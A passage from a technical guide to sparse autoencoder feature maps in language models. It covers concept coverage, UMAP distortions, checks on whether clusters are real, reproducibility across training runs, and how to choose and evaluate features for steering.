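The finding that the 34M dictionary covers only about 60% of London's boroughs depends on how Templeton and colleagues searched for features. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically indicated the concept. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

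This search would miss a feature that ranked sixth, was active only on an earlier token, or had a poor explanation. The true coverage of the boroughs could therefore be somewhat higher than 60%.

How often a concept appears predicts much of what a dictionary is missing. The earlier rule of about one occurrence per living feature is based on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided when the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of living features. By this rough rule, a concept that appears once in five million tokens is more likely than not to have a feature in the 34M dictionary, which has about 12 million living features, but probably has none in the 4M dictionary, which has about 2.7 million.

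The counts are approximate because the researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, so the count for the element lead also included uses of the verb. A larger uncertainty is whether a concept's frequency matters in the text used to train the autoencoders or in the text used to train Claude. The two closely resembled each other, so a rare concept was rare in both. If the autoencoders' text is what matters, adding more examples of a rare topic to it should help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts in a particular domain.

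Rarity causes similar gaps in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that purple underparts were too rare in a collection of bird images for an autoencoder to learn a feature for them. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed purple underparts. The paper also reports that even an untrained autoencoder matched concepts better as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Larger dictionaries offer more chances for an accidental match, so a user who measures coverage automatically should compare the result with that of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

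### Maps of open models

Goodfire's map of Llama 3.3 70B has clusters for cognitive biases, biomedicine, programming and physics. Another cluster groups several uses of names, including placeholders, citations and name prefixes, and a large, detailed one covers sounds and individual characters. Goodfire found this range surprising because the autoencoder was trained only on internet chats.

The islands of formatting tokens also include features for repeated parts of chats, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. Goodfire's other explanation, besides large magnitudes, is that the model and the autoencoder may have memorised text that appears in so many chats. A user with the decoder directions could scale them all to length 1 and redraw the map. If the islands remained, that would rule out the magnitude explanation.

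The map is most useful for finding fine distinctions, such as those between cognitive biases, that could be worth testing by steering. Goodfire had not verified that these features have different effects. Goodfire deprecated its demo and API in February 2026, so the open dictionaries described earlier are a better basis for new work.

The Gemma Scope map by Hussein and colleagues has a large share of features for programming and code, which they attribute to the training data. The findings on frequency support this, because if code is common in the text, even narrow programming concepts appear often enough to get their own features. The size of a region is therefore a poor guide to a topic's importance in the model's behaviour. Users can search the map for a concept and hover over a point to read its label, though a search may fail because the label uses different words.

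A single map covers only one layer. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares maps of different layers of Gemma 2 2B, using features whose labels matched a list of 1,448 everyday concepts. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in the first layer but formed clearer groups in the last. Across the whole list, the features separated into two large clusters in the middle layers and came together again in later layers.

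A second method, which draws overlapping groups of neighbours as a graph, revealed several smaller clusters in the middle layers that UMAP did not fully capture. It also showed that UMAP had distorted the closeness of two features for music albums, which were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space. Comparing layers in this way can help a user choose one where a concept is distinct, provided that distances in the original space confirm it.

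Large maps also become cluttered, which makes unusual features hard to find. On their zoomable map of SmolLM2, Marcílio-Jr and Eler looked for points far from dense groups and for landmarks with few features around them. Inside a cluster for punctuation, they found a feature for dashes and list markers that they describe as rare. Since this map places features by the text of their labels, an unusual label can make a common feature look rare. Checking how often such a feature is active would help show whether it is rare.

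### Comparing training data

Ghanadian and colleagues used maps to compare two versions of ALBERT, a small language model, that they had trained to detect suicidal thoughts. The first was trained on Reddit posts, and the second on a mixture of Reddit posts and posts that ChatGPT had written to cover neglected topics. The first model's map had only a few, scattered features for perfectionism, immigration and family issues. The second model had more features for each topic, often in compact groups.

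The researchers also measured the cosine distance between each model's average feature activations on posts about a topic and those on unrelated Reddit posts. A larger distance means the model separates the topic more clearly.

| Topic | Reddit posts only | With ChatGPT posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Financial crisis | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Immigration | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Hopelessness | 0.22 | 0.20 |
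| Unemployment | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics in the full comparison. But the test posts about each topic were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. The second model had trained on synthetic posts about suicide, so it may partly have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. That would increase the distances even if the model understood the topics no better. The declines for hopelessness and unemployment suggest that style is not the whole explanation.

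A developer could use such maps to spot topics that a classifier represents poorly and collect more examples of them. Repeating the comparison with real posts on both sides would be a better way to check whether the new data helped.

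## How to check that structure on a map is real

A cluster on a feature map may reflect how the language model represents concepts, but it may also be a by-product of UMAP or of the particular dictionary. UMAP's effect is easier to check, because anyone with the decoder directions can compare the distances between them with the distances on the map. Checking the dictionary's effect requires comparing it with a second dictionary trained on the same model.

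### Which readings are safe

| What the map shows | How far to trust it |
|---|---|
| Two features lie close together | They are usually related, but the exact order of neighbours is unreliable |
| Two features lie far apart | Weak evidence, since UMAP can separate close neighbours |
| Two clusters lie side by side | Weak evidence, since the arrangement depends heavily on the starting layout |
| One cluster is larger than another | Almost no evidence that its features are more varied |
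| Empty space separates two groups | The gap may be artificial |

Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, tested whether UMAP preserves differences in cluster size, using two artificial clouds of 500 points, one with ten times the spread of the other. UMAP drew them at about the same size, as expected from an algorithm that gives each point its own local scale.

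A gap on a map can be artificial. On a map of blood cells that started from a random layout, the natural killer cells formed two groups on opposite sides of the plot, although the groups shared many neighbours. UMAP's default spectral start did not produce this gap.

Large maps have a simpler problem, overplotting, in which points cover each other and hide how many there are. *scBubbletree* reports that overplotting made distances hard to judge on maps of 1.3 million mouse brain cells. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about nine times that many living features.

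### The dispute in single-cell biology

Most of the evidence on UMAP's distortions comes from biology, where researchers map cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct neighbours that appear in only one of the two sets, was above 0.7. On average, then, fewer than about 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data were also among its 30 nearest on the map.

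The map also preserved the broad arrangement of cell types poorly. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from each other, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the original rankings. Some distortion is unavoidable, because a theoretical result they cite shows that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their true values would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

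Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration is a neural network that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. It preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as UMAP did. They concluded that maps like UMAP's are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures only concern distances. They also measured whether a cell's neighbours on the map were its neighbours in the original data, and whether they were at least of the same type.

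| Measure (10 nearest neighbours) | UMAP and t-SNE | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Original neighbours that survive | Above 15% | Below 5% |
| Map neighbours of the same type | Above 90% | Below 62% |

The cell types came from clustering, which could have biased the comparison, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

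The two sides' measurements are compatible. Both found that a map loses most of the original neighbours, and no method in the reply kept more than 40% of them. They disagree about whether that matters, which depends on what the map is used for. UMAP places features near others of the same kind, which is mainly what someone browsing for related features needs. But it often gets distances wrong, so it is unreliable evidence that one cluster is closer to a second than to a third. Both sides advise against calculating anything from the two-dimensional coordinates.

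Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, measured how much the starting layout matters. They sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears from a random start and a much more faithful circle from a spectral start. They then compared the two starts on three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells.

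| Dataset | Distances preserved, spectral start | Distances preserved, random start | Layout repeated, spectral start | Layout repeated, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samusik | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Wong | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Han | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The first pair of columns gives the correlation between distances in the original space and on the map. The second pair gives the correlation between the cells' coordinates on the full map and on maps of random subsets. A map can be highly repeatable but inaccurate. For the Wong data, the spectral start produced almost the same layout every time, but distances on the map had a correlation of only 0.57 with those in the original space.

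### A graph instead of a flat map

Yan and colleagues argue that feature maps also suffer from distorted neighbourhoods and overplotting. Their alternative, ball mapper, does not flatten the data. It picks features as centres until every feature lies within a chosen radius of a centre. Each centre and the features around it become one node of a graph, and a link joins any two nodes that share a feature. By default, the software shrinks the radius by 10% at a time until no node holds more than five features.

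A node can show that a small group of features sits between two topics. One node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which connected food with animals. A chain of links also led from computer science to mathematics. Each step in such a chain is short, but the two ends don't have to be similar.

Yan and colleagues support the method with examples like these and with the pair of music album features that UMAP misplaced. They do not give a score for how much either method distorts the whole set. Their tool draws only features whose labels match a list of concepts, so a feature's true nearest neighbour may be missing from the graph.

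### Testing a cluster step by step

The quickest check on a cluster is to compute the cosine similarities between its features in the full space and compare them with those of random pairs from the same dictionary. If two clusters lie side by side on the map, the average similarity between features in one and features in the other should be higher than for most other pairs of clusters.

**One check is to measure how well the map preserves each feature's neighbours.** If 6 of a feature's 15 nearest features in the full space are also among its 15 nearest on the map, its score is 6/15, or 0.40. Among 16,384 features, chance alone would give about 0.001. Colouring each point by its score shows areas where UMAP preserved few neighbours, which an average over the whole map can hide.

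A cluster can be perfectly preserved even if the score is only 0.40. If 40 features form a tight group, and UMAP keeps them together but randomly rearranges them within the group, each feature's 15 map neighbours are a random draw from the other 39. The expected score is then 15/39, or 0.38. A useful additional check is to count how many of the map neighbours belong to the same cluster in the full space, much as Lause and colleagues did with cell types.

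**Rerunning UMAP with different seeds and settings** will change the features' positions and may rotate or mirror the whole map, so the runs should be compared by whether the same features stay together. At least one run should use a random starting layout, because runs that start from the same spectral layout can share its errors. The number of neighbours should also be varied, because Chari and Pachter found that switching between common values of this setting changed which cell types overlapped.

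One value may not be best for every part of the map. When Sankaran and colleagues varied the corresponding setting in t-SNE, a low value exaggerated the gaps between common cell types, while a high value blurred the gaps but scattered neighbours around the edge of the map. For questions about density, they recommend comparing UMAP with DensMAP, a variant designed to preserve density. On cells from a roundworm, DensMAP broke up fewer neighbourhoods than UMAP.

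Running UMAP with the same settings on random vectors of the same length as the decoder directions shows which clumps and strands it produces from noise. A stricter baseline uses random vectors with the same covariance as the dictionary, which keeps its overall shape but removes any finer grouping. Shuffling the labels among the features tests the cluster names. If a language model finds equally convincing names for the shuffled clusters, the original names are weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful.

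These control maps have to be drawn from scratch rather than added to an existing map, which UMAP also allows. When Chari and Pachter added uniformly random points to a map of cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. The same could happen to features from a second dictionary added to a map of the first.

One way to check a group on the map is to see whether its features also tend to be active together. Co-activation records and decoder directions are different kinds of data, so if the same features group together in both, the group is unlikely to be an artifact of UMAP.

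### *The Geometry of Concepts*

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran several tests of this kind in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They looked for structure at three scales in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms. In older work on word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. The researchers computed the differences between pairs of vectors and grouped similar differences together. If a single direction led from countries to their capitals, the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern would land in the same group. Their search of the decoder directions found mostly noise.

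To find out why, they examined the model's own activity in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. The main direction of variation mostly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate given groups relative to the variation within each group. The parallelograms then became much clearer.

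This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the method needs each pair's relation as input, which almost guarantees some improvement. Running it with shuffled relations would show how much improvement to expect from that alone. The result also concerns the model's activity rather than its features, so the search among the features still failed.

At the middle scale, the researchers asked whether features that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. The measure of co-activation that worked best was the phi coefficient:

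φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a) b(N − b))

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ is the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers in which only the first or only the second is. The first feature is active in a of the N blocks, and the second in b. If each is active in 100 of 10,000 blocks, they would be expected to overlap in one block by chance, and that overlap gives φ = 0. If they overlap in 50 blocks, φ is about 0.49.

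Li and colleagues clustered the features by φ, without using the features' directions, and called the resulting groups lobes. With two lobes, one covered code and mathematics and the other English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

The researchers then compared the lobes with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled cluster labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features left out of training. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what it achieved with random directions.

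These numbers rule out chance, and they do not depend on a two-dimensional map, since t-SNE was used only to display the lobes. They do not measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features, chance agreement varies so little that even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations above it. Lobes as broad as "code and mathematics" also help little in judging a cluster of twenty features, but a user could run the same two tests on smaller groups.

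At the largest scale, the baseline was a cloud that spreads equally in all directions. The real cloud is much wider in some directions than in others. When its directions are ranked from widest to narrowest, variance falls roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. So the hundredth-widest direction has about 11% of the variance of the widest in layer 12, but about a third in layer 0. Evenly spread random vectors are therefore too easy a baseline for a feature map, and random vectors with the same covariance as the features are better.

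Li and colleagues also conclude that features cluster most strongly in the middle layers. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they define their measure so that higher values mean more clustering but report lower values in those layers.

### Whether another dictionary would agree

A map can represent a dictionary faithfully and still show features that another training run would not produce. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

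By this standard, two dictionaries of 131K features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, a figure Delisle and Tan cite. Two dictionaries of 32K features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

A feature with a good label may not reappear in another run. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the second run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

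Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active per token, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries did. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of the original Gemma Scope that all its dictionaries started from the same random seed. Similarities between the dictionaries of neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to that seed.

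Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match, defined as a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, or, in a smaller group, in almost none. The dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, which may explain part of the difference.

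Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. The unstable features' labels were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from one run to the next, but the space they spanned together did. Each run seems to divide the same region into different directions, so the exact position of an unstable feature on a map is partly arbitrary. The shared region covers around 60% of the available dimensions, so its reappearance doesn't show that every small cluster is reproducible. Before relying on a feature, a user can look for its closest match in a second dictionary for the same layer.

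### Absorption and the size of the dictionary

Absorption can mislead even a careful user. It occurs when a broad feature stays inactive because a narrower one is active. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, based on work by Chanin and colleagues (2024), a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

Absorption can make a map disagree with co-activation even when the map is correct. If the direction for "lion" contains part of the direction for the letter L, the two features may lie close together on the map yet almost never be active on the same token. To check for absorption, a user can collect many words that start with L and see which features are active where the general L feature is off. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why training runs produce different dictionaries, partly because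 longer training increases absorption but made their dictionaries more alike.

There is no correct dictionary size that would settle such cases. Leask and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gerasimov and colleagues, showed that features change with the size of the dictionary and argued that they are not the basic units of a model. The number of points in a cluster therefore depends on the dictionary. For example, the count of eleven San Francisco features applies to the 34M dictionary, not to Claude 3 Sonnet itself. We can be more confident in a cluster if its topic also forms a group in a dictionary of another size.

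### Concepts that need more than one direction

A feature map shows each direction as a separate point, so it hides concepts that need several directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. They found similar circles for the months and, in GPT-2, for the years of the twentieth century.

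A two-dimensional feature is called irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two independent quantities, as might be possible with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are usually both active and depend on each other. For example, a point at the far right of the circle can only be at middle height.

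A sparse autoencoder could represent the circle with two directions, but it would then have to activate both for most days. The sparsity penalty instead favours learning many features in the same plane, each covering one part of the circle. Because these features have similar directions, UMAP would tend to draw them as a single clump, which may not preserve the order of the days.

To recover the order, Engels and colleagues grouped features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the model's activity on each token from one group at a time. They then plotted the rebuilt vectors with PCA, so each point is a token rather than a feature. The weekday circle appeared in the second and third components, so a plot of the first two would not have shown it. When they changed the activity of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found evidence that these models use the circles to calculate with weekdays and months.

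### Why related features lie close together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between directions can help a model when concepts tend to occur together. The original account of superposition does not explain clusters or circles, because if overlap only causes confusion, a model should spread its concepts as far apart as it can.

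They trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Each word i has a vector wᵢ, and the autoencoder estimates whether the word is present as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the other words. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping vectors, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually right. The negative constant bᵢ suppresses most of the false alarms. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the autoencoder reconstructed the word better with the rest of the passage than without it.

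Sharing directions in this way also requires smaller weights. Keeping every word separate takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, or one per word, while sharing takes only about one per dimension. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing. UMAP maps of the word vectors showed clear clusters of related words when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions brought the clusters back.

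The circle of months appeared too, and it was already in the text. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and PCA on the raw word records gives the same circle. These autoencoders are far simpler than a language model, but they show that a meaningful shape can arise from co-occurrence alone.

When the features' directions and co-activation agree, as they do for the lobes, the structure is real, but it may mean only that the features occur in the same kinds of text. Finding out whether two neighbouring features do similar things in the model takes an experiment on the model's behaviour.

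Some shapes do not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative position of pairs of large US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still learned a map of the country, and a linear formula almost perfectly recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the fit (R² = 0.98). Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

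A user who finds a circle or a line among features can check whether the same shape appears in the co-occurrence counts. If the shape is absent there, the model is more likely to have learned it for a calculation. But the model may also use a shape that does appear in the counts, as Mistral 7B does with its circle of weekdays.

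## How to choose a feature to steer

To choose a feature for steering toward a concept, a user first finds features that are active when the concept is present, then tests which of them make the model write about it. The test matters because many features that detect a concept well have little effect on what the model writes.

### Searching labels and comparing prompts

The quickest way to start is to search the feature labels for the concept. If no suitable feature turns up, a user can run a prompt that contains the concept and list the most active features. Templeton and colleagues did this for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active, and the next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

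Searching with a single prompt often turns up features for punctuation or grammar instead of the concept. A more reliable method is to run several prompts with the concept and several without it, and keep the features that are active on all of the first set and none of the second. The prompts without the concept should otherwise resemble those with it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents find features, describes Claude Opus 5 looking for a cat feature. The agent found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats, but the same feature reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters "cat". The agent rejected it and chose a feature for the animal.

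With more examples, a user can train a linear classifier on the feature activations and see which features separate the two sets. Templeton and colleagues used this method on secure and vulnerable code to find a feature for security flaws.

### Ranking candidates by attribution

Attribution estimates how much each active feature contributes to a particular output. The user picks two possible next tokens and takes the difference between their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient g of this difference shows how it would respond to a small change in each number of the residual stream. The attribution of feature i at a token is

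Aᵢ = fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · g)

The dot product is the rate at which the logit difference changes along the feature's decoder direction, and fᵢ(x) is how far the feature moves the activity in that direction. Their product estimates how much the logit difference would fall if the feature were set to zero.

In the earlier toy case, suppose g = (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). The "bridges" feature has an activation of 5 and a dot product with g of 0.08, so its attribution is 0.40. The "San Francisco" feature has an activation of only 2, but it matters more to this output because its dot product with g is 0.28, which gives an attribution of 0.56.

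Ablation measures the effect directly, but it needs a separate run for every active feature at every token. Attribution needs only one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient. Templeton and colleagues tested a pair of prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the effect of ablation had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation.

Templeton and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared "Sacramento" with "Albany". The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest ablation effects, but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with three of the ten most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With a different comparison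 token, the method sometimes identified general features for trivia or geography.

Newer evidence from more models supports the same conclusion. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested four pairs of models and dictionaries. When ablating a feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation, was right in only 17–35%. The probe probably scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens.

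Guo and colleagues also proved that activation data alone generally cannot determine how a model will respond to steering. Steering can change the model's activity in a direction that ordinary texts never vary, so two models could behave identically on all those texts and still respond differently when steered.

The formula above gives zero for any feature that is inactive on the prompt, but steering often means turning such a feature on. Guo and colleagues therefore average dᵢ · g over many prompts and multiply the average by the planned steering strength. This estimate is linear, so it is most accurate when the strength is small.

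### Inspecting the neighbours

Because of feature splitting, the best candidate may cover only part of the concept. Its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity may cover the rest, and a feature map is a convenient place to start looking for them.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether adding neighbouring features improves steering. They used common methods to rank features by how differently they respond to contrasting texts, then steered with a set of the top features. When they replaced half of the top 100 with random features ranked slightly lower, some of the new sets steered better. They then added close neighbours of the top features, giving less weight to less similar ones. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but by only 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. These results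 concern large sets of features, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing a single one.

The number of close neighbours a feature has may also affect how strongly it must be steered. In an example from *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a feature with many close neighbours crossed a threshold for refusal at a much lower strength than an isolated one. The proposed reason is that steering is never perfectly targeted. A feature with many close neighbours may therefore be easy to steer but more likely to affect related concepts too.

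*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looked for ways to predict a feature's side effects before steering it, using 300 features in each of four models. Screening features in advance reduced side effects on new texts, but the best predictor differed between models, so a user would have to check which one works for their model.

### Why detecting a concept is not enough

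A feature's activations show which inputs it responds to. Its effect on the output depends on what the later layers do with its decoder direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that this effect must be measured by changing the feature.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) found the same split for directions built for a known concept rather than chosen from a dictionary. Across 15 tasks and ten models, directions built from activations were best at detecting the concept, while directions built from gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour.

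*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two roles with separate scores. Both scores use the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores directly to the feature's decoder direction. The 20 tokens with the highest token scores, which the feature seems to promote, form a list ℓ.

The input score measures whether the feature responds to the same words. The researchers take up to 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active and collect the most active token from each. If T is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that are in ℓ:

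S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

The output score measures whether raising the feature makes those words more likely. The researchers run the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the highest feature activation to the chosen feature. They then find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary,

P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

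Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a rank of 1,000 reduces P by only 0.4%. In practice, the output score is close to the increase in the probability of a single word.

Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the difference. One responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

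Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were mostly high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced words that tend to accompany the concept. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

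### What filtering by output score gains

To test the filter, Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of features of the same size showed no significant gain. Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens from ℓ.

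A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores each steered reply on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2.

| Features used in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result, no filter | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
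| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published result. Compared with its own unfiltered run, however, the strictest filter raised the score only about 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. A user who needs one of those concepts has to try another feature or layer.

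The output score works best for concepts with characteristic words, such as "hair". A feature for flattery might change the tone of a whole reply without making any one word much more likely. This may explain why Arad and colleagues found low output scores in the middle layers, even though Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully from its middle layer.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

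Sparse autoencoders with more interpretable features steer somewhat better on average. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models. They ranked them by how well a language model could predict the features' activity from their labels, and separately by steering score on AxBench. The two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance (Kendall's τ = 0.298). The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative for those with 520 or more.

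Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to select features without using their labels. They amplify one feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its k most likely next tokens changes:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

They then keep the features that change C the most in either direction. This gave average steering scores of 0.29 to 0.40 on the three models, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 when features were selected by output score and 0.13 to 0.17 without selection. But they tried several subsets for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best, which may have inflated the result. The measure also doesn't account for which tokens become more likely, so a feature that only disrupts the model could rank highly.

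Wang and colleagues report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection (τ = −0.07). But they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. A dictionary that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is useless for choosing a dictionary.

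### How the dictionary affects steering

Goodfire found that narrower and sparser dictionaries from around the middle of the model are better for steering. It expects broader dictionaries from early or late layers to be better for classification. Goodfire gives no measurements for this, but feature splitting in large dictionaries is a plausible explanation. Rare concepts are an exception, because a small dictionary may lack features for them.

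In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) got a smaller dictionary by penalizing large weights when training autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in one dictionary stayed alive. The share of live features that reappeared across three training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

They then steered with 300 random living features from each dictionary, using three prompts per feature. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But the 13.0% figure leaves out 115 features for which the labelling model gave no valid explanation. Counting all of those as failures would lower it to 8.0%. Labels also predicted steering success better with the penalty, but the correlation between label quality and success was still only 0.14, up from 0.06.

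Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, but they did not test an ordinary dictionary of the same size. A user choosing between published dictionaries could try the same concept in a small one and a large one.

### How well AI agents choose features

In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues gave ten AI agents 20 concepts each, including Portuguese, job postings and clinical symptoms. The agents had to find the best feature for each concept among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope dictionary. They could write test texts and see which features were active, then had to submit one feature per concept.

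The rank score compares the feature's prominence on texts about the concept with that of a reference feature chosen by experts. The separation score measures how well the feature's activation distinguishes those texts from others. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears in steered replies than in replies that are unsteered or steered in a random direction.

| Chosen by | Rank | Separation | Steering |
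|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
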